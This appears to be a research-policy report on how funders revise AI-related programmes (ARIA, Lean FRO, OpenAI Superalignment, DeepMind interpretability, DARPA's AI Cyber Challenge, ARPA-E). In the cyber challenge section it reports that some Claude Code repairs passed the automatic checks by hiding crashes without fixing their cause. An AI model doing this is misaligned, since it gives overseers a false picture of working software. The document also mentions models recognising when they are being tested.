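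Forethought also estimates that the future would be 30–50% more valuable if humanity avoided a takeover in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, partly because a slower transition makes extreme concentration of power less likely. On that estimate, focusing on the early date is better only if a researcher could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in that case. Forethought calls this a rough note and isn't very confident in its methods, so the distinction between people and money is more useful than the percentages.

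Work that prepares for the later date may still need to start early. Forethought gives the example of building an AI safety community in China, which matters more if AI develops slowly but will take years. A three-year programme that starts in early 2027 would run past Forethought's first date and end long before its second. The programme's director could reasonably ask for some usable results within the first year, start the slowest work at the same time, and hold back part of the budget until a later review.

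## Programmes that were revised or ended since 2023

Four well-documented programmes have changed course since 2023, but faster AI progress was the main cause in only two of them. ARIA cancelled the largest award in Safeguarded AI because frontier models improved faster than it had expected, and the Lean FRO, which develops the Lean proof language, shortened its planning period for a similar reason. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team amid disputes over computing power and priorities, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back on a method that didn't work well enough.

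### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA (2024) published its first thesis for Safeguarded AI in February, and work began in the middle of the year. ARIA planned to keep the most capable AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems, each with a mathematical guarantee of safety in its intended setting. A "gatekeeper" would check the guarantees. ARIA hoped that a few valuable products, such as software for balancing an electricity grid, would persuade people that companies should release powerful AI only in this way.

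| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Theory projects, plus £14.2 million for software and interfaces | Existing contracts continue, with wider aims and more money for the area |
| Machine learning | One £18 million award to a non-profit | Cancelled before any award |
| Applications | £5.4 million for a first phase, then a second call to build products | First phase runs to its end, second call dropped, £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects |

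In a minor first revision, ARIA responded to feedback on the thesis by moving the call for applications teams from last to second, so that practical needs could shape the tools early. Nine teams took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford group planned to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries across Britain's power grid.

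For the machine-learning part, ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full bids, though anyone could apply. Bidders had to find at least £3.6 million in conditional funding from elsewhere by the 1 October 2025 deadline.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme director, describes what happened next. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, because general models would soon have many of the abilities that the winner was supposed to develop. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised they could stop so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved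 the decision on a call. ARIA explained it publicly on 28 November.

ARIA acted impressively fast, partly because it hadn't signed a contract. If it had discovered the problem six months later, a new organisation would already have been hiring people. But even by then, applicants had written long proposals and asked other funders for millions of pounds, some without any preparatory funding from ARIA.

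There is some evidence that Dalrymple was right about general models. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which off-the-shelf models had to write code and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes a more practical example, in which the Lean FRO used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and to prove that decompressing a file always returns the original data. None of this shows what a specialised team could have achieved with £18 million. The Lean score in particular left plenty of room for improvement, but the general models that the team would have had to beat were also improving.

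Better general models couldn't replace everything that ARIA cancelled. The award was also meant to create a non-profit with unusually strong security and a board bound to act in humanity's interest, and such an organisation was still needed after models became better at mathematics. The new plan includes research on how to govern these tools, but no new institution to put the findings into practice.

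The cancellation also removed the team that was supposed to approve the tooling software's requirements in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in 2027. ARIA's revised thesis lists maintenance, documentation and governance of the open-source toolkit among its open questions. Removing one part of a programme can leave other parts with nobody to use or maintain them, even when the reason for removing it is sound.

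#### From power grids to cybersecurity

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second applications call, which would have funded teams to turn their ideas into products. It let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few of the best. One first-phase team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. It was still working with industrial partners in late 2026, but could no longer expect funding from a second call.

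ARIA gives two reasons for changing the programme's goal. The first is rapid technical progress. The original argument relied on the assumption that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper would have been a safer way to get the benefits. ARIA says that rapid progress has proved this assumption false. The second reason is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, which is a political judgement that slower progress might not have changed. ARIA doesn't say how much weight it gave to each reason, so rapid progress explains the cancelled £18 million award better than it explains the new goal.

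The new goal is resilience, which means making society harder to damage with AI. The programme will develop tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct. It will test these tools first in cybersecurity. Ammann argues that finding and fixing bugs one at a time helps attackers about as much as defenders, because defenders also need time to install each fix. She hopes AI can do for much more software what HACMS did for a few vehicles.

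By then Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had taken over as director from Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser after almost three years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors typically serve three years, which can be extended by two, and argues that the time limit makes them more decisive. The handover fits that model, although it is hard to separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of both people already knowing the programme well. At the handover ARIA promised not to change the existing tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives.

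Those teams had good reason to want that promise. ARIA (2025) had offered them 27 to 30 months of work, with a review after the first 12. Another 22 projects were working on the underlying theory, aiming to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the mathematical languages. Better models didn't make that definition less useful, and a sudden change could have broken up groups that had only recently started working together.

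The call for cybersecurity projects, published on 20 May 2026, looks very different from the one ARIA had cancelled. Applicants had until 1 July to submit proposals of up to five pages, and ARIA planned to start the projects on 1 September. Each team would have two to four people, about £2.5–3.5 million, and up to £200,000 of computing power for every eight-week cycle.

In each cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. A separate red team then attacks it for a week, and in the last week the builders study the results and agree a new target with ARIA. A project that runs from September 2026 to November 2027 has time for eight cycles, so it can move to harder targets several times as AI improves. ARIA expected to fund three to six building teams but had announced eight projects by November. It keeps the call open and reviews new proposals every quarter.

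This plan is much more flexible, but nobody yet knows whether it works. The first projects had been running for less than three months by late November. Even complete success would solve only part of the problem, because ARIA estimates that attacks on the software itself, without tricks such as phishing or tampering with suppliers, account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. A proof also guarantees only the properties in its specification, so ARIA pays people to attack verified systems.

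ARIA stopped the £18 million award after a few conversations, but about 11 months passed between the application deadline for the cybersecurity projects and their planned start. The tooling teams kept working in the meantime. For the rest of the programme, finding better work took much longer than deciding what to drop, and the end date did not change.

ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* describes its changes to AI programmes as "bold revisions" that stay true to their original intent, but this is only partly true of Safeguarded AI. The programme no longer tries to build agreement that powerful AI should pass through a gatekeeper, and no longer plans to create the institution that would have developed one. Its method, formal verification, has survived best because better AI reduces the effort needed to use it.

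ARIA's toolkit may still face competition from Lean. ARIA argues in its thesis that existing proof software was designed for people and needs rebuilding for AI agents, but Lean's developers are already adapting their software for agents.

### The Lean FRO

The Lean FRO, which began work in 2023, has shortened its plans from a year to six months. Its *Roadmap* lists three yearly plans, running from August 2023 to July 2026. The next plan covers only September 2026 to February 2027. In it, the Lean FRO explains that its field is changing "too quickly to commit to a plan a year ahead".

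The organisation chooses its own work, so it could make this change by publishing a shorter plan. A six-month plan can still be wrong, but it has less time than a yearly one to become badly outdated. If the time horizon of frontier models doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year but less than threefold in six months.

The clearest example of dropped work is a debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a running program to find the cause of an error. Users had repeatedly asked for one, but the FRO decided not to invest in it for now because AI agents are already very good at finding bugs and suggesting fixes, so a debugger "matters less every month". The work would also have taken up the time of its compiler engineers, who are in short supply.

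This is a reasonable decision, though the roadmap doesn't include any measurements to support it. Agents might work better with a debugger, and some programmers can't or don't want to send their code to an AI company. But if people are still asking for a debugger in February, the FRO can add one to the next plan with a delay of only six months.

The same engineers are taking their time over Lean's compiler, which turns code into programs that a computer can run. It needs several deep changes to make those programs faster and handle memory better. The FRO plans to spend the rest of 2026 designing these changes and start implementing them in early 2027, because "rushing them would be a mistake". Shorter planning periods therefore don't have to mean shorter projects. The FRO has more time for the compiler, which people and agents will both use, because it chose not to build a debugger that AI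 might soon make unnecessary.

AI has also created new work for the FRO. Agents are now responsible for much of the use of some automatic proof tools in Lean, so the FRO wants error messages and documentation to work as well for agents as for people. It is turning an experimental program that connects agents to Lean into a finished product, after customers asked for this. It also wants every user to recheck proofs routinely with independent software, since an error in the main checker could let through many false proofs.

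The FRO has also started using agents for its own research. In a project called Hex, people write specifications for algebra software, and agents write the code and prove that it meets the specifications. The FRO says the software already competes with the best unverified software, which would be remarkable if outside tests confirm it. In another project, Tau Ceti, mathematicians choose what to prove, agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers decide whether to accept them into a shared library.

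It is too early to judge the switch to six-month plans. The FRO will measure the success of its new tools for writing and sharing mathematics by the number of active users and by the documents they publish, but it hasn't set a target for either. Without targets, the plan is easy to adjust, but it will be hard to tell if it has failed.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team had the most ambitious plan of the four and lasted the shortest time. Its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, announced it in July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* and gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people.

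The OpenAI team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. This required a way to train the system on tasks that people can't judge well, and a way to check what it had learned. The team would also train badly behaved models to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

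The team produced some results quickly. In December 2023 it published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which tested whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a stronger model. The team trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an extra training technique, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor but below its own full ability. This first experiment was encouraging, but people supervising a superhuman system might face quite different problems.

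In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week, about ten months into a planned four-year programme. It moved the remaining members to other groups, saying this would integrate safety work more closely with the rest of its research.

There is good evidence that resources played a part. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had been struggling for computing power and that its research was getting harder to do. Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and never came close to providing the 20% it had promised. The sources were anonymous, but their account agrees with Leike's. OpenAI also hadn't said how much of the promised computing power the team would get each year.

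Leike also left because of disagreements with OpenAI's leaders. He said they had differed over the company's priorities for some time, and that safety had taken second place to products. Sutskever's reasons are less clear. He had voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and soon said publicly that he regretted it. But when he left, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, so his departure is not clear evidence for Leike's complaints.

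There is little sign that faster models had made the research obsolete. The team existed because its founders thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade, so rapid progress was a reason to continue. Competition between AI companies may have hurt the programme indirectly by making chips more valuable for products.

Much of the research agenda outlasted the promise of computing power, although its schedule was perhaps too optimistic. In June 2024 OpenAI published the team's work on the internal workings of GPT-4, and Leike moved to Anthropic to continue studying many of the same problems. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 are a small, narrow version of what Superalignment wanted to build. OpenAI now aims to have an autonomous AI researcher by early 2028, less than a year after the team's original deadline.

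### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. For much of 2024 it concentrated on sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, ideally ones that people can recognise as concepts. That summer the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 of these autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

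The team then tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity, including kinds of request that the detector hadn't seen in training. It compared them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on that activity. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* reported the results in March 2025.

The linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar requests. Detectors that used features from sparse autoencoders did noticeably worse on unfamiliar requests, and training autoencoders specially for chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as one tool among several.

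Poor results, rather than a new model, led to this decision. The autoencoders performed worse than a simpler method that needed less compute on the same model, and they would have done so even if AI progress had stopped in 2024. The researchers who had built the tools made the decision themselves, less than a year after releasing Gemma Scope. They published a result that reflected badly on a method they had put a lot of work into, which probably deserves more credit than a quick reaction to a new model would.

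The test only covered cases where researchers already know what they are looking for, because a linear probe needs labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders might be more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, and the team found them helpful for spotting problems in its data. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 academic paper, makes this argument. The negative result is therefore strong evidence against using the method for known concepts, but much weaker evidence against other uses.

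In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change in the team's work. Instead of aiming mainly for a complete explanation of how networks work, the team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, start with the simplest method that might solve them, and measure progress on concrete tasks. The change was partly due to better models, which now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone is testing them. This gives researchers more realistic problems on which to try their methods.

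Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on sparse autoencoders in the Superalignment team, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that a full understanding of neural networks is still worth pursuing and that the field has made real progress towards it. The two sides disagree mostly about how long to wait for useful results. Judging every method by how useful it is now may lead researchers to give up on one that needs another five years, but if they never set a practical test, they can't easily tell whether a method is working slowly or failing.

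DeepMind has scaled back the slower work but hasn't abandoned it. The same month, it released Gemma Scope 2, a larger set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for the newer Gemma 3 models.

### Comparing the four programmes

| Programme | Main cause of the change | Who decided | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | Faster models, then also doubts about international agreement | Programme director and ARIA's leaders | £18 million award, second applications call, gatekeeper goal | Tooling contracts, formal verification, end date |
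| Lean FRO | Faster change in the field | The FRO itself | Yearly plans, debugger | Lean, slow compiler redesign |
| Superalignment | Computing power and disagreement over priorities | OpenAI's leaders, after both team leaders resigned | The team and its four-year goal | Parts of the research, in other groups and at Anthropic |
| DeepMind interpretability | Poor results from one method | The research team | Priority for sparse autoencoders | The team, and the method as a minor tool |

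The new plans at ARIA and the Lean FRO are only a few months old. DeepMind's team has had longer, but nobody can say what it would have found if it had kept its old priorities. Superalignment is the only one of the four that clearly failed to finish its planned work, and a shorter plan wouldn't have fixed the problems that caused this.

These cases also don't show how often programmes need to change, because this section includes only programmes that changed. Most of what is known about ARIA, the Lean FRO and DeepMind comes from the organisations themselves, which have an interest in presenting their decisions as wise. Programmes that should have changed and didn't are harder to find, because organisations rarely announce that they are continuing as planned.

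Some programmes have kept to their plans and done well. DARPA announced its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023 as a two-year contest to build systems that find and fix software bugs automatically. It held the semi-final in August 2024 and the final in August 2025, as planned. In the final, the systems found 54 bugs that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 bugs that nobody had planted. In the semi-final, they had found 22 planted bugs and fixed 15, though the two rounds weren't the same size.

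DARPA set the problem, the dates and the scoring, but let the teams choose their methods and switch to better AI models as they came out, so faster AI progress helped them. ARIA might have kept its machine-learning award if it had asked for a result that any model could help to produce, instead of a specialised capability that general models were about to acquire.

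## Fixed deliverables compared with adjustable ones

A research plan can fix four things: the problem, the outcome that evaluators will measure, the method and the date. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge kept its problem and dates, adjusted how it measured success, and left the method to the teams. AI progress affects these four things very differently, although people often call all of them "the deliverable".

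Suppose a programme's problem is how to make hospital software harder to attack. Its measured outcome might be the share of bugs a new tool repairs in a standard test, its method might be training a specialised model, and its date might be August 2029. If general models become good at repairing bugs in 2027, the method is obsolete and the test may be too easy, but hospitals still need safer software.

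| What the plan fixes | What this protects against | What it exposes the programme to |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Drift towards easier or more fashionable work | Carrying on after the problem has gone away |
| Measured outcome | Goals lowered to fit the results | A test that becomes too easy, or that teams can pass without solving the problem |
| Method | Constant switching, and parts that don't fit together | Better methods from elsewhere |
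| Date | Repeated extensions, and results that come too late | Rushed or unreliable work |

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project is a well-known case of a fixed method. The trade ministry launched it in 1982 with a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge. Its planners chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, and special parallel machines to run it. The researchers built the machines, but by 1992 ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that there was little demand for the special ones, even though people still wanted computers that could reason.

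The Human Genome Project kept its final goal but replaced its intermediate goals twice. It began in 1990 with 15 years to sequence human DNA and a set of goals for the first five. In 1993, two years before those goals were due, its American leaders wrote new ones because mapping methods had improved faster than expected. In 1998 they replaced the goals again and moved the finish from 2005 to 2003, partly because a private company had entered the race. They met the new date. The comparison with Japan's project is a little unfair, since sequencing a genome has a natural end, unlike work on reasoning.

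### New models in the AI Cyber Challenge

Seven of the challenge's 42 entrants reached the final. Each finalist built a system that had to find and repair bugs in real open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing power and $50,000 of credit for language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the seven systems in *SoK*, using the systems' code and the contest's records. Several of these researchers had competed in Team Atlanta, which won, and others had helped run the contest, so they are well informed but not neutral.

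DARPA announced its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023, before any of the language models that the finalists came to rely on existed. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Andrew Carney, the programme director, listed the three models that each team used most. Of those 21 choices, 16 were models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released in April or May 2025, a few months before DARPA announced the winners. Every team's three included at least one of these models.

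The teams had made their systems easy to upgrade. Five of the seven used LiteLLM, software that lets one program send requests to models from several companies. Trail of Bits, which came second, divided the work into small steps so that mid-priced models could handle them. Two teams trained open models for the task, but only one used its model in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that prompting commercial models was cheaper and more predictable than training a model.

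DARPA would probably have chosen the wrong method if it had fixed one in 2023. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, says in the podcast *AIxCC* (2025) that competitors were sceptical of AI at first and expected traditional program analysis to win. Zhang and colleagues tested the main traditional technique, fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing found 34 of the final's 63 planted bugs in the laboratory. The finalists' systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, largely thanks to language models. But the best systems combined the two approaches, so requiring teams to use only language models might also have been a mistake.

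### How the organisers changed the test

DARPA was less rigid about the outcome it measured. In the semi-final, a system could earn points for repairing a bug only after it had found an input that triggered the bug. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing bugs but bad at finding them, so in the final the organisers checked each repair against inputs from all the teams. The semi-final had also used a separate set-up for each piece of software, which took a lot of engineering. The organisers replaced these with Google's OSS-Fuzz, a standard testing system. The final added new tasks, such as judging warnings from other tools and matching each bug with its repair. Teams had bigger budgets and ran their own computing infrastructure.

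Zhang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to perfect such a contest in advance when AI is changing so fast. The organisers held three unscored practice rounds before the final, which let them and the teams find faults while these were still easy to fix. But Zhang and colleagues report that teams had to keep adapting to new rules and new AI at the same time, and risked burnout.

The changes also make progress harder to measure. DARPA reported that teams found 86% of the planted bugs in the final, up from 37% in the semi-final, and repaired 68%, up from 25%. Better systems surely explain some of this increase, but the final had different software and rules, and only the seven strongest teams took part. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its system, also notes that the two formats differed substantially.

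### What the final showed

DARPA even corrected the number of planted bugs, from the 70 it first announced to 63, in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), so the 54 that the teams found made up 86% of the total instead of 77%. Zhang and colleagues count 25 bugs that nobody had planted, of which the systems repaired 12, whereas DARPA announced 18 such bugs and 11 repairs in August 2025.

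DARPA's best-known cost figure, about $152 per successful task, is much too low as the price of a repaired bug. According to Carney, a successful task could be a repair, but it could also be an input that triggers a bug, a correct judgement of a warning, or a correct match between findings. The seven systems spent $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted bugs they repaired. That figure overstates what one system would cost, because the teams were all paying to solve the same problems.

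The fixed date rewarded reliability at least as much as skill. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences between teams to stability. Two strong systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because one piece of software needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that reliably applied fairly simple techniques could have come in the top three. DARPA had good reason to test reliability, since a tool that crashes is little use to a hospital. However, a low score doesn't show that a team's research was poor.

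Slightly different scoring rules would also have changed the order. Theori earned more points than Trail of Bits before penalties for inaccurate submissions but finished 8.7 points behind after them, losing second place and $1.5 million in prize money. That may have been the right outcome, because checking bad repairs wastes developers' time.

A fixed measure can also count work that doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code the inputs that triggered each planted bug and let it try to repair the bugs. Its repairs for 53 bugs passed all the automatic checks, but expert reviewers found 20 of those repairs wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. A contest that used only the automatic checks would have counted 53 successes instead of 33.

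Those 33 correct repairs should also concern anyone building specialised tools. Although Claude Code wasn't built for the contest, the August 2025 version repaired over half the planted bugs for about $120 in model fees. It had much easier conditions than the finalists, since it didn't have to find the bugs or manage dozens of jobs at once. The finalists repaired 16 bugs that neither Claude Code nor a simple repair agent could. They also failed to repair nine that at least one of those two could, mostly because of problems elsewhere in their systems.

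General models have improved considerably since then. Zhang and colleagues describe a jump in early 2026 in how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and other models could find and repair bugs. They expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, though they think traditional tools will still help because models make things up and their results vary from run to run. A new system might therefore not need a design as complicated as Team Atlanta's, which has eight repair agents. If DARPA had planned a four-year contest with the same test, many of the planted bugs would probably have become too easy before the final.

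### Changing milestones at ARPA-E

DARPA changed its test once between two public rounds, while ARPA-E, the agency for high-risk research at the US Department of Energy, adjusts individual projects continually. ARPA-E's programme directors meet each team at least once a quarter and can change the project's milestones, budget and end date, or recommend ending the project.

The best data on this comes from Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who analysed ARPA-E's internal records for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The average award was $2.3 million, and projects were originally due to last between six months and four years. Directors added an average of about $200,000 and half a year per project. They added or deleted milestones in at least 45% of projects, and in 17% they did so about once a year or more. The true share of projects with changed milestones is probably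 higher, because the database often didn't record a change to a milestone's target or due date.

Directors ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. They rated each project green, yellow or red every quarter, and nearly all the projects they ended were red at the time. But a red project had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter, and some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row. A rule that ended every project after two red ratings would have stopped those projects before they recovered.

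A later paper, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), found that directors changed timelines especially often and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects whose time or money they had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can limit a funder's losses and make it easier to take risks at the start.

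That is a reasonable conclusion, but it doesn't show that changing milestones improved the research. ARPA-E had no comparison group with fixed milestones and didn't systematically record why directors made each change. The projects with cuts may have produced less because directors had correctly identified the weak ones, or because the cuts hurt them. We can't tell from the ratings either, since the directors who gave them could also change the milestones. A project's rating could go from red to green because the work had improved or because its milestone had become easier.

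Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* quotes Goldstein as saying that start-ups patented at twice the rate after an ARPA-E award, even allowing for other factors. This suggests that the agency's support helped, but the benefit could just as well have come from money, advice and prestige as from flexible milestones.

A longer record might not settle the matter. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2018) point out that agencies like ARPA-E and DARPA hope for a few enormous successes, which are too rare to measure in time for most political decisions. All four had worked on the National Academies' review, so much of the evidence on ARPA-E comes from the same small group.

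They also describe a stricter period at DARPA from 2001, when its director Tony Tether made more use of "go/no-go" milestones, which ended a project if the team missed them. During his time, the share of DARPA's funding that went to academic researchers fell by half. Strict milestones may have put universities off, but Tether was also moving the agency towards research the military could use sooner, which would have favoured companies anyway.

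### Foreign aid and the value of judgement

Research on foreign aid provides a larger comparison between tight and loose control. In his book *Navigation by Judgment*, the political scientist Dan Honig analysed more than 14,000 aid projects from nine agencies and wrote eight case studies in two countries comparing the American and British aid agencies. According to Devpolicy's *New perspective on aid delivery* (2018), he found that projects generally did better when agencies let staff use their own judgement. This freedom mattered most where conditions were unpredictable and performance was hard to measure.

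A manager who has to hit a target for the number of teachers trained may keep running courses after learning that the schools have no books. A manager with more freedom could buy the books, but head office would find it harder to tell whether the manager had spent the money well. The same trade-off is plausible in research.

In a passage quoted in *Thought Provokers*, Honig calls relying on judgement "a second-best strategy", for cases where tight control would do more damage. His evidence is observational, so agencies that trust their staff may do better because they hire better people or face less political pressure. It also comes from aid workers, who are adapting to local conditions rather than to a technology that improves every few months.

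His two conditions still help in deciding what to fix in advance in AI research. All of this research is unpredictable, but some of its results are easy to measure. A funder can hold a team to repairing a bug or producing a proof that a computer can check, so it makes sense to fix the outcome and leave the method open. It is much harder to measure whether researchers understand a neural network better than they did last year. A fixed target there would push them towards whatever they can count, so the funder has to rely more on experts' judgement.

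### The case for fixed deliverables

The main argument for fixed deliverables is accountability. A funder, often spending public money, chooses a team because of what it promises. If the promise can change at any time, nobody can say whether the team kept it. Changes can also be unfair to the losing bidders, since one of them might have been better at the new goal.

Fixed deliverables also protect a programme from drift. A director may change a target because a new model has made it too easy, then drop an application because a partner has left, then redefine the goal to fit the remaining work. Each change can be sensible even if nobody would have funded the resulting programme. Safeguarded AI lost its original goal through changes that ARIA could defend individually, although the new programme may well be better than the original.

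Researchers who are about to miss a target have a strong reason to decide that it was the wrong one. They may sincerely believe this, since research usually turns up reasons why the original plan was naive. But if they can change the target themselves, they can avoid ever missing it, and the funder can't tell whether the programme succeeded.

Small teams often need certainty more than the freedom to change plans. A team of four that has hired a specialist and bought equipment can't easily switch to different work partway through a project, while a large organisation can reassign staff and pay lawyers to amend the contract. Frequent changes to deliverables might therefore favour large institutions, even if the funder only wants to be flexible.

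These are good arguments, but most of them support fixing the outcome and the date, not the method. DARPA could hold the cyber teams to account whichever language model they used. Fixing the method would have made it easier to check that the teams were following the plan, but wouldn't have shown whether the plan was good.

Fixed targets don't stop people from aiming low either. Applicants who know they can't change a target later will prefer to promise something they have nearly done already. ARPA-E's directors could make later milestones harder when a team met the early ones too easily, which a funder can't do under a fixed contract.

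The best protection against lowered goals is to separate the people who propose a change from those who judge the result, and to keep the old target on record. A team could report its results against both the original and the revised target, and say why the target changed and who approved it. This takes little time, and it would have answered several of the questions that Goldstein and Kearney couldn't. A funder could also let teams change their methods freely, require an outside evaluator's agreement before they change the target outcome, and treat a new problem as a new programme.

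If a funder changes the goal after a small team has hired people, it should pay for the extra months those people need to adjust. Practice rounds like those in the AI Cyber Challenge also help, because teams find out about a new rule before it counts. Small teams would still have less certainty than under a fixed contract, so a funder that wants many of them to apply should probably accept some outdated deliverables.

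### Targets relative to the best general model

A fixed outcome can be absolute, such as solving 80% of the problems in a test, or relative, such as scoring ten percentage points higher than the best general model available on the day of delivery. DARPA's expMath has absolute targets. A relative target rises as AI improves, so nobody has to renegotiate it, and it measures what the programme has added beyond general progress.

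The table applies both kinds of target to four invented results.

| Best general model at delivery | Team's system | Absolute target: 80% | Relative target: 10 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | Missed | Met |
| 60% | 82% | Met | Met |
| 78% | 82% | Met | Missed |
| 93% | 97% | Met | Missed |

Under the absolute target, the team in the first row fails even though it has built something much better than anyone could rent. The team in the third row passes even though it has added almost nothing. The relative target is impossible to meet in the fourth row, because no system can score ten points higher than a model that scores 93%. Near the top of the scale, it is better to compare errors. The team's system makes three errors per hundred problems and the general model makes seven, so the team has removed more than half of the remaining errors.

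The biggest weakness of a relative target is that the team can't control it. A group might do excellent research for three years and still fail because an AI company released a new model the week before the test. Good teams may ask for more money to take that risk, or apply elsewhere. The uncertainty is worst for small teams, which gain the most from knowing in advance what they must deliver.

The funder also has to decide what counts as the best general model. A model that can run code and try ten times will usually do better than the same model with one attempt, and some of the strongest models may be available only to selected customers. A team that runs the comparison itself has an incentive to give the general model a weak prompt. An independent evaluator should therefore run the general model, with a similar budget and the same tools, under rules that the funder and the team accept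 at the start.

A team could also pass by putting a thin layer of software around the best general model, but its lead might vanish with the next model release. The evaluator could check for this by testing the team's software with a newer model. If the lead disappears, the software's benefit was probably temporary.

Detecting a small difference between two systems requires a large test. Suppose one system solves 80% of problems and another solves 85%. If each system gets a separate set of problems, a standard calculation shows that an evaluator needs about 900 problems per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both systems the same problems usually reduces that number, but the 63 planted bugs in the AI Cyber Challenge would still be too few.

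Despite these weaknesses, the comparison is worth running even when the contract has only absolute targets. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future contests run the organisers' own baseline systems alongside the competitors. If DARPA had published a general coding agent's results next to the teams' in August 2025, people would have known at once which repairs needed a specialised system. The funder could also pay teams for meeting an absolute target and add a bonus for beating the general model, so that a good team would still earn something if a newly released model outperformed its system.

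Relative targets work only for outputs that do a task a general model can also attempt. A dataset on how people do research without AI cannot be scored against a general model, and neither can a new institution. An absolute target for size, quality and date is still the sensible choice for these outputs, and the director's main job is to make sure that people will still want the result.

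## How to stage the money and how often to review the plan

A programme director can respond to a change in AI only if some of the budget is still uncommitted. Under staged funding, the funder releases the money in parts, or tranches. The first tranche lets teams start work and often covers six to twelve months. Later tranches depend on review points, when the funder checks the plan against conditions it wrote down at the start, called triggers. The funder also keeps a reserve for work that nobody could have described in the original plan.

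The £20 million programme described earlier puts £18 million into three-year projects, half of which become obsolete after a year. With ordinary contracts, the director has only £2 million for new work. If the contracts let the funder stop any project after the first year with three months' notice, the director also gets back £6 million from the obsolete half, minus £0.75 million for the notice period. The director then has £7.25 million for new work.

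### Contracts that allow changes

Under a phased contract, the funder pays for one phase at a time and must decide to continue before paying for the next. A funder can also set aside the whole sum at the start and keep the right to withdraw it, so the money continues unless the funder intervenes. In *Science*, the White House's science director, Kratsios (2026), asks American agencies to propose more grants funded upfront, ideally for five years or more, so that researchers feel less pressure to produce intermediate results just to secure the next payment. Agencies would still review the work periodically and could take money back to spend elsewhere.

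Whether funding stops or continues by default matters because funders are slow and directors get attached to projects. A phased contract makes it easier to end a weak project, since the funding stops unless someone renews it. But if the decision comes late, a good team runs out of money too. DARPA took 35 weeks from the expMath deadline to UCLA's contract, and a delay like that between two phases could break up a small team.

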